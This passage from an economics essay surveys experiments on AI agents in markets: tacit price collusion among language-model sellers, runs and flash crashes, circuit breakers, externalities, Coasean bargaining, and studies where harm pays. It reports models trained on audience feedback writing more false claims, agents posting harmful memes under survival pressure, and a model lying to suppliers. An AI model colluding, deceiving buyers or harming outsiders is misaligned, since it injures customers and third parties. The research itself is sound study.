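Other experiments found the opposite problem. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, traces modern research on collusion between pricing programs to Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that two Q-learning programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price. Fish and colleagues then put GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market with instructions to maximise long-run profit. These agents also reached high prices without communicating, and their written plans mentioned the danger of price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

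Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Lee tested four sellers at a time, using cheap models from four companies with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and kept short notes. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. When all four sellers used the same model, those using Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from colluding, those using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent, and those using a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none, because they set prices so high that they drove buyers away.

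Such prices can last if sellers are patient. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If the others then charge the competitive price for good, its profit falls to 0.08. Keeping the high price pays, by the earlier formula for cooperation, if the seller's discount factor is at least 0.54, which a patient seller's easily is.

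In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how patience affects prices. They told agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and compared the resulting prices with the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
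| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience or when one knew less about its rival. It largely disappeared with five sellers, but having four does not reliably prevent it, since Lee's Claude and Gemini markets also had four. Mixing models does not always help either. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. In Lee's experiments, adding Gemini made markets more collusive and adding Claude made them less so.

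How a firm deploys its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using language models to sell identical products. Agents that read the full record of past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents received only summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices for many rounds at a time. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

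High prices alone do not prove collusion. In the double auction, the language models often failed to reach the competitive price, although economists usually assume that sellers will reach it unless they collude. GPT-5 nano would have earned more by charging less. A more informative test is to have one seller cut its price and see how the others react. If they punish the cut and later return to the old price, this suggests a collusive strategy.

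Differences between the experiments may help explain why some agents ruined each other and others colluded. The basic firms in The Crash saw only three days of their own history, sold an identical product and could go bankrupt. Lee's sellers saw 20 rounds, sold slightly different products and could not go bankrupt. An agent that can see a long price war in its records has more reason to avoid starting another. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so this explanation is only plausible.

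### A cure or a cartel?

Average prices in the stable markets in The Crash ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, with a unit cost of $1. If firms have equal sales, they break even at $1.33. The lowest average is 9 per cent above that, which leaves a firm little to spare, and the highest is about twice the break-even price. Firms run by Sonnet 4.6 survived at $1.94 with no special instructions, at least when customers compared three firms. A price of $2.69 is therefore hard to justify as necessary for survival, though it is less than customers paid after most of the Gemini and GPT firms had failed.

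A cartel punishes members that cut prices, whereas a stabilising firm is instructed to leave its price alone, so a more efficient rival can undercut it and keep the customers. But a firm can raise prices across the market without punishing anyone. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set high prices and, once the market had settled, responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Its rivals priced a few cents below it and earned more than it did, while buyers paid high prices to all of them.

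The case for stabilising firms depends on where they set their prices. A firm acting alone is sensible to refuse to sell below its own full cost. But if one software supplier gives every firm in a market the same target price, well above cost, buyers are affected as if the firms had agreed on a price. The instructions in *Agent Bazaar* set a minimum price but no maximum. A market operator could require firms to justify their minimum from their actual costs, and investigate when prices stay far above that minimum.

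An agent that values next year's profit will maintain its software and treat its suppliers honestly, but it will also avoid price cuts that could start a price war. Making all agents short-sighted would weaken collusion, but it would also discourage maintenance and honest dealing. It may be better to remove other conditions that collusion needs, such as access to every rival's latest price. Agents don't need that information to look after a forest or keep their promises. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, giving one seller less of it cut the price increase by two-thirds, even though both sellers remained patient.

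Instructions not to collude may help, but the evidence conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. In another study that Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban did not reduce collusion between agents choosing how much to sell, but outside enforcement did.

### How speed makes errors worse

A trading error costs more when an agent can repeat it quickly. Suppose an agent loses $1 on every trade and its owner notices after ten minutes. The owner loses $10 if the agent trades once a minute, but $60,000 if it trades 100 times a second. Other agents may also react to the bad trades before anyone can correct the error.

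In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4 per cent that day, lost another 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced the start of the crash to an automated program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts for an investment fund. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

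Karten and colleagues describe The Crash as a language-model version of the 2010 flash crash, but the simulated firms failed over days or weeks as they lost money on their sales. In the flash crash, buyers disappeared within minutes because programs were reacting to one another's trades.

Agents can also damage a market by leaving it at the same time. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, describes a simulation in which investors could redeem their shares in a fund or stay invested. If too many redeemed, the fund could fail and leave those who stayed with nothing. Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund could have survived every investor leaving.

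The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect". When an investor program stays in the fund and the fund defaults, the program gets nothing and lowers its estimate of the value of staying. Redeeming brings a small but certain payment. After a few defaults, the program redeems every time, so it never gets the good results that would correct its estimate. All the investor programs learn to redeem in this way, so they leave together.

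In the simulation, investors built on language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, they acted unpredictably, because identical agents given the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Giving each agent a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health made their decisions more alike. The simulation compared types of AI but did not vary their speed. Faster agents would leave less time to stop a rush to redeem.

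Language models can also start runs themselves. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 agents deposits in a bank that could survive if they kept their money in but might fail if many withdrew. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77 per cent of trials. In a similar test, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and 83 per cent of trials ended in failure. These results are compatible with those of Anand and colleagues, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the outcome depended on what the agents expected each other to do.

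### Circuit breakers

A column in Mint traces circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading automatically, to the crash of 19 October 1987, when automatic sell orders helped to drive the Dow Jones down by almost a quarter that day. US stock exchanges now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, they close for the day. Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may also help to contain mass redemptions by AI investors.

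Several levels of restriction are useful because early warnings are often wrong. Suppose a crash would cost traders $500,000, and a halt that prevents it costs them $10,000 in missed business. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 2 per cent. Limiting every agent to one price change a minute might cost only $500 and prevent half the loss. That limit is worthwhile above 0.2 per cent, so the operator can impose it much sooner.

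In an agent market, the operator might therefore begin by slowing agents down when the price moves unusually fast. If the price keeps falling, the operator could reject orders far from the recent average price and limit the size of each trade. It would stop all trading only if these measures failed. The operator could also respond to signs other than price, such as sales below cost in The Crash or the share of investors asking to leave a fund. A small charge on each interaction could also slow agents down, although it would also apply to useful trades.

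The operator also needs a plan for restarting. If it just reopens the market, the same programs may send the same orders again. It can first require owners to confirm that their agents are working properly, and cancel old orders unless the agents renew them. It can then collect new bids and asks for a few minutes and choose the single price at which the most trades can take place. This should suit language models better than open haggling, since the agents in the double auction wasted many turns on one-cent improvements.

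A trading pause works best when the cause of the problem is temporary, as in the 2010 flash crash. It would do little for the firms in The Crash, which would have the same reasons to undercut each other when trading resumed. They need lower costs, fewer competitors or a different way of setting prices.

Circuit breakers can speed up a crash. If agents know that trading will stop when prices have fallen by 7 per cent, those that want to sell have a reason to hurry once the fall reaches 5 per cent. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 with limits of 5 and 7 per cent. It closed the market early twice in its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed the early closures on traders rushing to sell before the halt.

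Agents that have promised to stay have no reason to join a rush to withdraw. Fu and colleagues let depositors form coalitions whose members could not withdraw without notice, and bank failures fell from 77 to 26 per cent. For the lenders, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower worked best. Both methods succeeded when many agents joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Fewer agents joined in the early rounds when they were paid to commit.

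Halting a market causes harm even when it works. Traders who urgently need cash can't sell, and nobody can see what an asset is worth. If a second market stays open, sellers may move there and push its price down instead, so linked markets need to coordinate their halts. A trader that profits from a halt may try to cause one by placing large orders at absurd prices. The operator can make this harder by basing its triggers on completed trades from many different owners. But it can't protect everyone who depends on the market. A shop whose agent buys stock each morning may have nothing to sell that day, even though neither the shop nor its customers caused the halt.

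## Costs that fall on people outside the deal

Ordinary deals between agents can harm outsiders. Suppose a buyer's agent will pay up to $10 for a list of local plumbers and their prices, and a seller's agent can compile it for $4. They agree on $7, so each side gains $3. To compile the list, the seller's agent sends thousands of requests to a small directory website, and the extra traffic costs the website's owner $8. That loss exceeds the traders' combined gain of $6, so total welfare falls by $2, although both agents did exactly what their principals asked.

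If the traffic had cost the owner only $5, the deal would have raised total welfare by $1. An efficient rule would prevent the original deal but allow this one. Whether the owner should get compensation for the $5 is a separate question of fairness.

Some losses to outsiders don't lower total welfare. If one plumber cuts prices and takes customers from another, the customers gain at least part of what the rival loses. But Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price changes can reduce total welfare when people lack information or some markets are missing, and at least one of these conditions nearly always holds.

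### How agents harm outsiders

Agents can congest a service that many people share. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated marketplace where customers look for contractors. In a small market, AI improved the matches. When every customer in a large market had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, the share would have fallen only to about 10 per cent, so they must have answered fewer in total. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. This was a single simulation with invented customers, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown.

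Low-value data can spoil a shared database. Suppose agents share a library of 1,000 software fixes, of which 900 work. Because each contribution earns a small credit, other agents then add 9,000 untested fixes, of which 2,700 work. The library now has four times as many working fixes, but they make up only 36 per cent of the total, down from 90. If testing a fix costs 10 cents, the average cost of finding one that works rises from 11 cents to 28.

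Floods of automated requests burden whoever has to read them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after receiving too many worthless reports, many written with AI. Automated messages also tell recipients less about the sender. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a job application or personal message is valuable partly because it shows that the sender made an effort. Once agents write such messages, sincere senders can no longer stand out in this way. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back a barrier, perhaps by charging for each post.

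Agents' energy use harms people who have no connection with the market. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents may negotiate more and more often to get their users better deals. Some of this effort only moves money from one side to the other. Suppose a negotiation uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which releases 120 grams of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $200 of harm. The agents' owners pay for the electricity but not for the harm, which comes to 2.4 cents. That is small compared with the value of most deals, but a million such negotiations a day would do $24,000 of damage daily. A carbon tax on power stations would cover this cost without anyone having to monitor the agents.

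Finally, two agents can profit by deceiving someone else. Suppose a seller's agent pays a marketing agent $20 for false reviews, and a hundred shoppers switch to the seller's product. If the seller earns $1 from each shopper, it gains $80 after paying for the reviews. If another product would have been worth $3 more to each shopper, the shoppers lose $300 in total. Lies can also harm honest traders. If suppliers learn to distrust buyers after lies like Claude Opus 5.5's in the vending test, honest buyers will find it harder to get a discount.

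### A service that everyone overuses

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou explained congestion using two roads between the same places. The same problem arises when agents choose between querying a private copy of a database and querying a shared service. Suppose the private copy always takes 1 second to answer. The shared service takes *x* seconds, where *x* is the fraction of agents using it, so it takes half a second if half of them use it and 1 second if they all do.

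The shared service is never slower than the private copy, so every agent picks it and waits 1 second. They would have been no worse off if the shared service had not existed. If a planner sent a fraction *x* of the agents to the shared service and the rest to the private copy, the average delay would be

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1

The average delay is lowest, at 0.75 seconds, when *x* is 0.5. Half of the agents then use the shared service and wait 0.5 seconds, while the other half use private copies and wait 1 second. When the agents choose for themselves, the average delay is 4/3 times as long as this minimum. No agent waits longer under the even split than it did before, but the split doesn't last because an agent on a private copy can save almost half a second by switching to the shared service. The agent ignores the small delay it adds for everyone already using that service.

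At the even split, one more user adds a total of 0.5 seconds to other agents' delays, so the right Pigouvian tax is a toll worth 0.5 seconds. Using the shared service then costs *x* + 0.5, which equals the cost of the private copy when *x* is 0.5. The average delay falls to 0.75 seconds, but agents on the shared service are no better off than before, because they wait half a second and pay a toll worth another half. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth 0.25 seconds per agent. Every agent benefits if the operator shares the revenue equally, but none does if the operator keeps it.

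Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in a network of any size if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. Many computer services slow down much more suddenly as they approach capacity. If the delay is *x*¹⁰ instead of *x*, all the agents still pick the shared service and wait 1 second, but a planner could cut the average to about 0.28 seconds by keeping only 21 per cent of them off it. The ratio grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

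These results assume that each agent decides alone and accounts for a tiny part of the traffic. A single owner of all the agents would choose the even split without a toll, because all the delays would fall on its own agents. With two owners of equal size, each minimising the delay for its own agents, the average delay is 0.78 seconds, and with ten it is 0.92. Congestion is therefore worst when many small owners share a service, which is also when collusion on prices is difficult.

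### Coase's alternative

A toll requires someone who knows the size of the harm and has the power to charge for it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase asked when the people involved could settle the matter themselves. Galiani retells his example in *AI at Your Side*, where a rancher's cattle stray and trample a farmer's crops. Suppose they do $100 of damage a year, and a fence would cost $60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher builds the fence and saves $40. If the law allows cattle to roam, the farmer pays for the fence and saves the same $40. The fence gets built under either rule, and the law only determines who pays for it. If the fence cost $150, nobody would build it under either rule, because the damage would cost less than the fence.

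According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. Galiani notes that Coase never accepted the name, and argues that textbooks miss the main subject of Coase's paper, legal institutions. When bargaining is expensive, the parties may never reach an agreement, so who starts with the rights matters a lot.

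Some theoretical work supports applying the idea to software. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes work by Scheid and colleagues on pairs of agents that learn by trial and error. Without property rights, such agents may be unable to reach the best combined outcome, because each ignores its effect on the other. Suitable payments between them restored a version of Coase's result.

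### Krier's case for bargaining at scale

A delivery firm can't negotiate with every household on its route, so most places have general traffic rules. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make such negotiations practical. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows what they want and can bargain with millions of other agents. Obadia (2026), in a research plan published by the British funding agency ARIA, likewise expects AI to make finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements much cheaper.

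In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a price for entering each street. Suppose a shortcut would save the firm $3. Forty households live on the street, and the fumes do each of them 2 cents of harm. The firm pays them 80 cents in total and the truck drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and asks for $5, the price rises to $5.78 and the truck goes another way. Under either a ban or free access, the truck's route would be the same in both cases. In an emergency, the residents' agents could drop the price to zero.

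The argument resembles Hayek's in that the people involved know things a council doesn't, such as which street has a child with asthma or which delivery is urgent. Cheap bargaining could also help people who now have little influence. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing, and software could hold payments until both sides had kept their promises.

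Krier's proposal would still need courts to enforce contracts and governments to stop people who want to release a pathogen, since no payment could make that acceptable. He would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money. He also accepts that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them. In a later interview, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption" and described the essay as mostly aspirational. He expected agents to handle calendars within a couple of years, but thought bargaining over noise would take longer because local councils would have to adopt it.

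### Which costs agents can lower

Agents can already search for affected people, exchange offers and arrange small payments far more cheaply than lawyers can. That should be enough to settle some disputes between a few parties, such as a website owner and a company that runs a crawler. Agents may do less to reduce other obstacles to a deal. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can understand, and whether that person should be liable for it. Anyone dealing with an agent also needs proof that it represents the person it claims to represent.

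Large platforms may have reasons to keep bargaining difficult. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, warns that they can restrict communication between agents to stop customers from leaving. A reader replying to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's website adds that suppliers may not find it worth using computing power to negotiate with every consumer.

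The number of negotiations can also grow quickly. If 500 trucks each bargain with 10,000 households, they need five million negotiations. If each household posts one price instead, the trucks can read a list of 10,000 prices. Strange Loop Canon makes the same argument for prices. Posted prices only reduce the number of messages, though, and a household can still post a price far above the harm it actually suffers.

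### Why two parties may fail to agree

Suppose a delivery firm wants to use a private lane and needs one household's consent. The firm knows how much the shortcut is worth to it, and the household knows how much money would make up for the noise. Neither knows the other's amount, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The household's agent can get a higher payment by exaggerating the harm, and the firm's agent can get a lower one by understating the benefit. If both agents do this, the firm and the household may miss a deal that would have made both better off.

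Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. When either side may walk away, no outsider adds money, and neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, some worthwhile deals will fail. This holds even if negotiation is instant and free, so faster or cheaper communication can't eliminate these failures. In the lane example, the best possible procedure leads to a deal only if the benefit exceeds the harm by at least $25. That happens 28 per cent of the time, although a deal would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time.

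Even so, bargaining does well in this example compared with simpler rules:

| Rule for the lane | Average gain to both sides together |
|---|---|
| Use it whenever the benefit exceeds the harm | $16.67 |
| Best possible bargaining | $14.06 |
| Fixed fee of $50, equal to the average harm | $12.50 |
| Complete ban | $0 |
| Free access | $0 |

Bargaining captures 84 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 75 per cent for the fee. This supports Krier's case for small disputes, if the parties can find a procedure close to the best one. Real agents may do worse, since language models missed many worthwhile trades in the double auction. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people settle partly because their time is scarce, but agents can carry on many negotiations for much longer. An agent that loses little by waiting has less reason to make a reasonable offer.

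Better evidence can leave less room for exaggeration when a harm is measurable. For example, a website's owner can use server logs to estimate what a crawler's traffic cost. How much a family minds noise can't be measured this way. More information also may not help agents reach better deals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which tests the effects of giving language-model agents private information, reports that it can improve the opportunities they identify without improving the results they achieve. Krier wants every agent to be a tireless advocate for its principal, but such an advocate will exaggerate whenever that brings a better price, unless its principal or the law forbids it.

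### Why large groups find it harder

Suppose a factory's pollution harms 10,000 residents by $0 to $16 each. The average is $8, so the total is about $80,000. The factory has the right to pollute but could stop for $50,000, or $5 a resident, so the residents would gain from paying it to stop. But one resident's offer hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so each can free-ride by claiming to suffer very little and hoping the others will pay. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that as such a group grows, the chance that any voluntary scheme will raise the money falls towards zero, even when everyone knows that the benefits exceed the cost.

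If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory needs their consent, and each resident can hold out for more than the harm they suffer. Each can demand $16 with little fear of being the one who ruins the deal. The factory may then have to offer $160,000 for $80,000 of harm, so it would give up even if polluting were worth $100,000 to it. Once all the others have agreed, the last resident can demand almost everything the factory still stands to gain.

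*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that replace workers with AI. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, which also reduces other firms' sales. Yet each firm gains by automating, whether or not its rivals do. The paper argues that free negotiation wouldn't solve this, because firms can't check how far their rivals have automated and so can't enforce an agreement to limit automation. Agents that could audit a rival's operations might remove that obstacle, but each firm would have to give them access.

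To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one offer to a developer. He argues that members do best by answering honestly, since exaggerating could prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price. But this holds only if a member's own figure can't raise the price that member receives. The club could, for example, fix a price in advance and sell if most members accept it. Anyone whose harm exceeds the price would then be outvoted and bound by the result. Such a club can be very useful, and members may join willingly, but it avoids holdouts by removing each member's right to refuse.

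His second proposal is a fee on high claims, such as a yearly charge of 2 per cent of the price a resident demands. Someone who demands $10 million to block a building would owe $200,000 a year, which would discourage bluffing. But the fee would fall most heavily on the people who suffer most. A family that truly needs $50,000 to accept diesel fumes, because of a child's asthma, would owe $1,000 a year, while a neighbour who doesn't mind the fumes would owe almost nothing.

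A toll works better in large groups because total harm becomes easier to predict. If the 10,000 residents' harms are independent and evenly spread between $0 and $16, the total will usually be within about 1 per cent of $80,000. A regulator still has to find out the average harm, but it can then set an accurate charge without asking any resident for a figure. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* makes a similar distinction between small and large groups. A noisy bakery can offer its neighbours free bread, but it can't bargain with a whole city about air pollution, and pollution that crosses borders requires governments to cooperate.

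### Who has rights, and who is missing

Before anyone can bargain over a harm, the law has to decide who has the right to cause or prevent it. In the interview, Krier suggests starting from existing rules. Under an 11 pm curfew, people who want quiet before 11 would pay their neighbours not to party, and people who want to party after 11 would pay their neighbours to accept the noise. He agrees that choosing such rules is a political matter. The choice also affects how much harm people threaten to cause. If agents had a right to flood an inbox, its owner would have to pay them to stop, and anyone could create a thousand more agents to collect the same payment. No one could make money this way if the owner had the right to refuse messages.

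Starting rights also matter because people differ in wealth. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Both sides agree to the deal, but the low price reflects the farmer's poverty as well as the harm. Differences between agents could widen the gap. In Anthropic's office market, stronger models got higher prices for the same goods. Krier proposes public vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent, much as courts provide lawyers for people who can't afford them. Vouchers could bring most people who have no agent into the market, but wouldn't give them more money to bargain with.

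People not yet born can't use vouchers. Suppose a deal today will cause $1,000 of harm in fifty years. Preventing that harm is worth $228 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and only $8.50 at 10 per cent. The people who will suffer the harm can't offer the difference, however easy bargaining becomes. A government could appoint an agent to bargain for them, but that agent could spend only what living people gave it, unless the law also gave it the right to refuse the deal.

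## Experiments in which harming others pays

The theory of externalities predicts that agents will do too much harm when their principals don't bear the consequences. Language models might not behave this way, because developers train them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and a model could keep to that training even when it loses customers to a less scrupulous rival. Researchers have used simulated audiences, markets and shared resources to test whether models do.

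### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract readers. For the sales task, the model read a real Amazon product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different life stories, each of whom commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch most customers chose. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the procedure with politicians' biographies and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social media users. They instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful.

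Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages against their sources. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean training had made no difference to the audience.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
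|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Training raised the win rate in all six cases and the share of false or misleading messages in five. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The share of Qwen's campaign messages that used populist language also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent.

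Qwen's false social media posts had the largest relative increase, 189 per cent, rising from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Some of the other increases are too small to be sure of. El and Zou's headline figures pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged exactly the same share of the trained and untrained models' pitches.

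The results also leave open whether the false claims persuaded the audience. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer false claims. A model that learns to write more specific pitches may please customers and also make more mistakes, even if the mistakes themselves don't increase sales. An experimenter could test this by correcting the false claims in the winning pitches and running the contests again.

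Simulated audiences are cheap and can compare thousands of messages under identical conditions. They can also predict human taste to some extent. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), which is very close to the simulated result.

However, neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. A lie that wins a comparison may therefore lose the seller money over a year. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims and penalise invented ones.

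The results also depend on whom the simulated audience represents. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, misleading sales pitches still rose by an average of 18 per cent, but false claims in elections did not rise on average. Simulated customers are most realistic where the real customers are also AI agents, because a real seller would also be trying to persuade a language model.

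OpenAI's systems blocked El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election content, but did not similarly restrict training it for sales or social media engagement.

### A market that punishes harm

Harmful messages brought no penalty in *Moloch's Bargain*, but in *MemeEconomy*, a simulation by Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), moderators remove some of them. Agents read about a news event, choose a meme and post it in an online forum to earn "karma", a score based on users' votes. The memes range from harmless jokes to ones with slurs, invented claims about public figures or calls for violence.

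A meme with a base score of 800 earns 4,800 karma in the right forum. Moderators remove 30 per cent of harmful memes, and the agent loses four times the base score, or 3,200 karma, for each removal. A harmful meme with the same base score earns an average of 2,400, half as much as a harmless one. Harmful memes tended to have slightly higher base scores, but Sakib and colleagues calculated that choosing one was still worse in all 98 events. The agents knew that moderators might remove harmful memes, but not how the simulation set the scores.

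Ten models competed in a tournament in which each could see the others' karma. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harmful memes least often, in 22 to 23 per cent of rounds, and took the top three places with between 69,000 and 74,000 karma. Two Gemma models chose harmful memes about 90 per cent of the time and came last, with 40,000 and 32,000. The pattern was weaker in the middle of the ranking, where Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time and came fourth.

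Agents kept choosing harmful memes even though doing so reduced their karma. In separate tests with three models, telling agents that they would be eliminated if they missed a karma target raised the share of harmful choices from 30 to 39 per cent. Without this rule, telling them to pursue karma aggressively had no clear effect. In the main single-agent runs, agents under pressure chose harmful memes more often from the first round, before they could have learned whether this earned karma. When three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, their share of harmful choices rose by a further nine percentage points on average. However, the harmful category was broad. Sakib and colleagues reviewed 380 choices in this category by hand and judged 152 of the memes genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

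Removals didn't appear to make agents more careful. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent of the time after a round without one. A gap like this can appear even when no agent reacts to removals, so it doesn't show that punishment made agents behave worse. For example, if agent A always chooses harmful memes 90 per cent of the time and agent B 20 per cent, most of the memes that moderators remove are A's, so A accounts for most of the rounds that follow a removal. Harmful choices then make up 77 per cent of those rounds and 51 per cent of the others.

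Changing the risk of removal gives better evidence. Sakib and colleagues told agents that moderators would remove 50 per cent of harmful memes instead of 30. The higher risk should have led to fewer harmful choices, but the agents chose harmful memes slightly more often, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they penalised harm differently. El and Zou's audiences rewarded appeal and never discovered a lie, whereas Sakib and colleagues made the penalty large enough that harm lost money. In a typical event, harmful memes would have been competitive only if moderators had removed fewer than about 9 per cent of them.

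The studies also differed in whether agents changed after winning or losing. El and Zou made their models more like the winners after each contest, while the agents in *MemeEconomy* stayed the same however much karma they lost. A penalty might reduce harm over time if owners trained agents on their karma or replaced those that earned little, since both would favour less harmful models. But in the meantime, agents may behave more harmfully if their owners tell them they must hit a target to survive.

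### Why careful agents lose sales

Moderators could recognise a harmful meme, but many kinds of carelessness are hard to see, and a careful agent then has trouble getting paid for its extra work. For example, testing a software update takes time and computing power. Say a tested update costs $8 to produce and is worth $10 to the buyer, while an untested one costs $3 and is worth $4. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay enough to cover the cost of either.

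If half the updates are tested but buyers can't tell which, an update is worth an average of $7. No buyer will pay the $8 that a careful seller needs, so the careful sellers leave. Buyers then realise that the remaining updates are untested and pay at most $4. George Akerlof described this kind of adverse selection in 1970, using the market for used cars. Everyone would have been better off with a reliable way to show which updates had been tested. Careful agents also take longer, so they may lose jobs to faster ones.

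Proof of testing helps in this example because the testing protects the buyer. Some precautions protect outsiders instead, as when a crawler slows down to avoid overloading small websites. The client gains nothing from the slowdown and may prefer a faster crawler, even if the difference is obvious.

Karten and colleagues studied hidden quality in the Lemon Market, the second simulation in *Agent Bazaar*. Twelve sellers run by Gemini 3 Flash advertised used cars to twelve buyers, each of whom saw at most five listings at a time. One fraudster controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars, worth $5,000 each, as much better ones. A buyer who paid $30,000 for one would lose $25,000. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When fewer than 30 per cent of the ratings for one of the fraudster's sellers were positive, the fraudster replaced it with a seller under a new name, which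 started with a score of 80 per cent.

The buyers avoided most of the fraud. The fraudster took less than 5 per cent of the revenue when it ran three sellers, and between 10 and 17 per cent when it ran nine, depending on the buyers' model. But purchases fell from about ten a round to six, partly because fewer honest cars were for sale and partly because buyers passed on more of the listings they saw. Buyers didn't make full use of the ratings, although honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and the scores for the fraudster's names fell to between 40 and 50 per cent.

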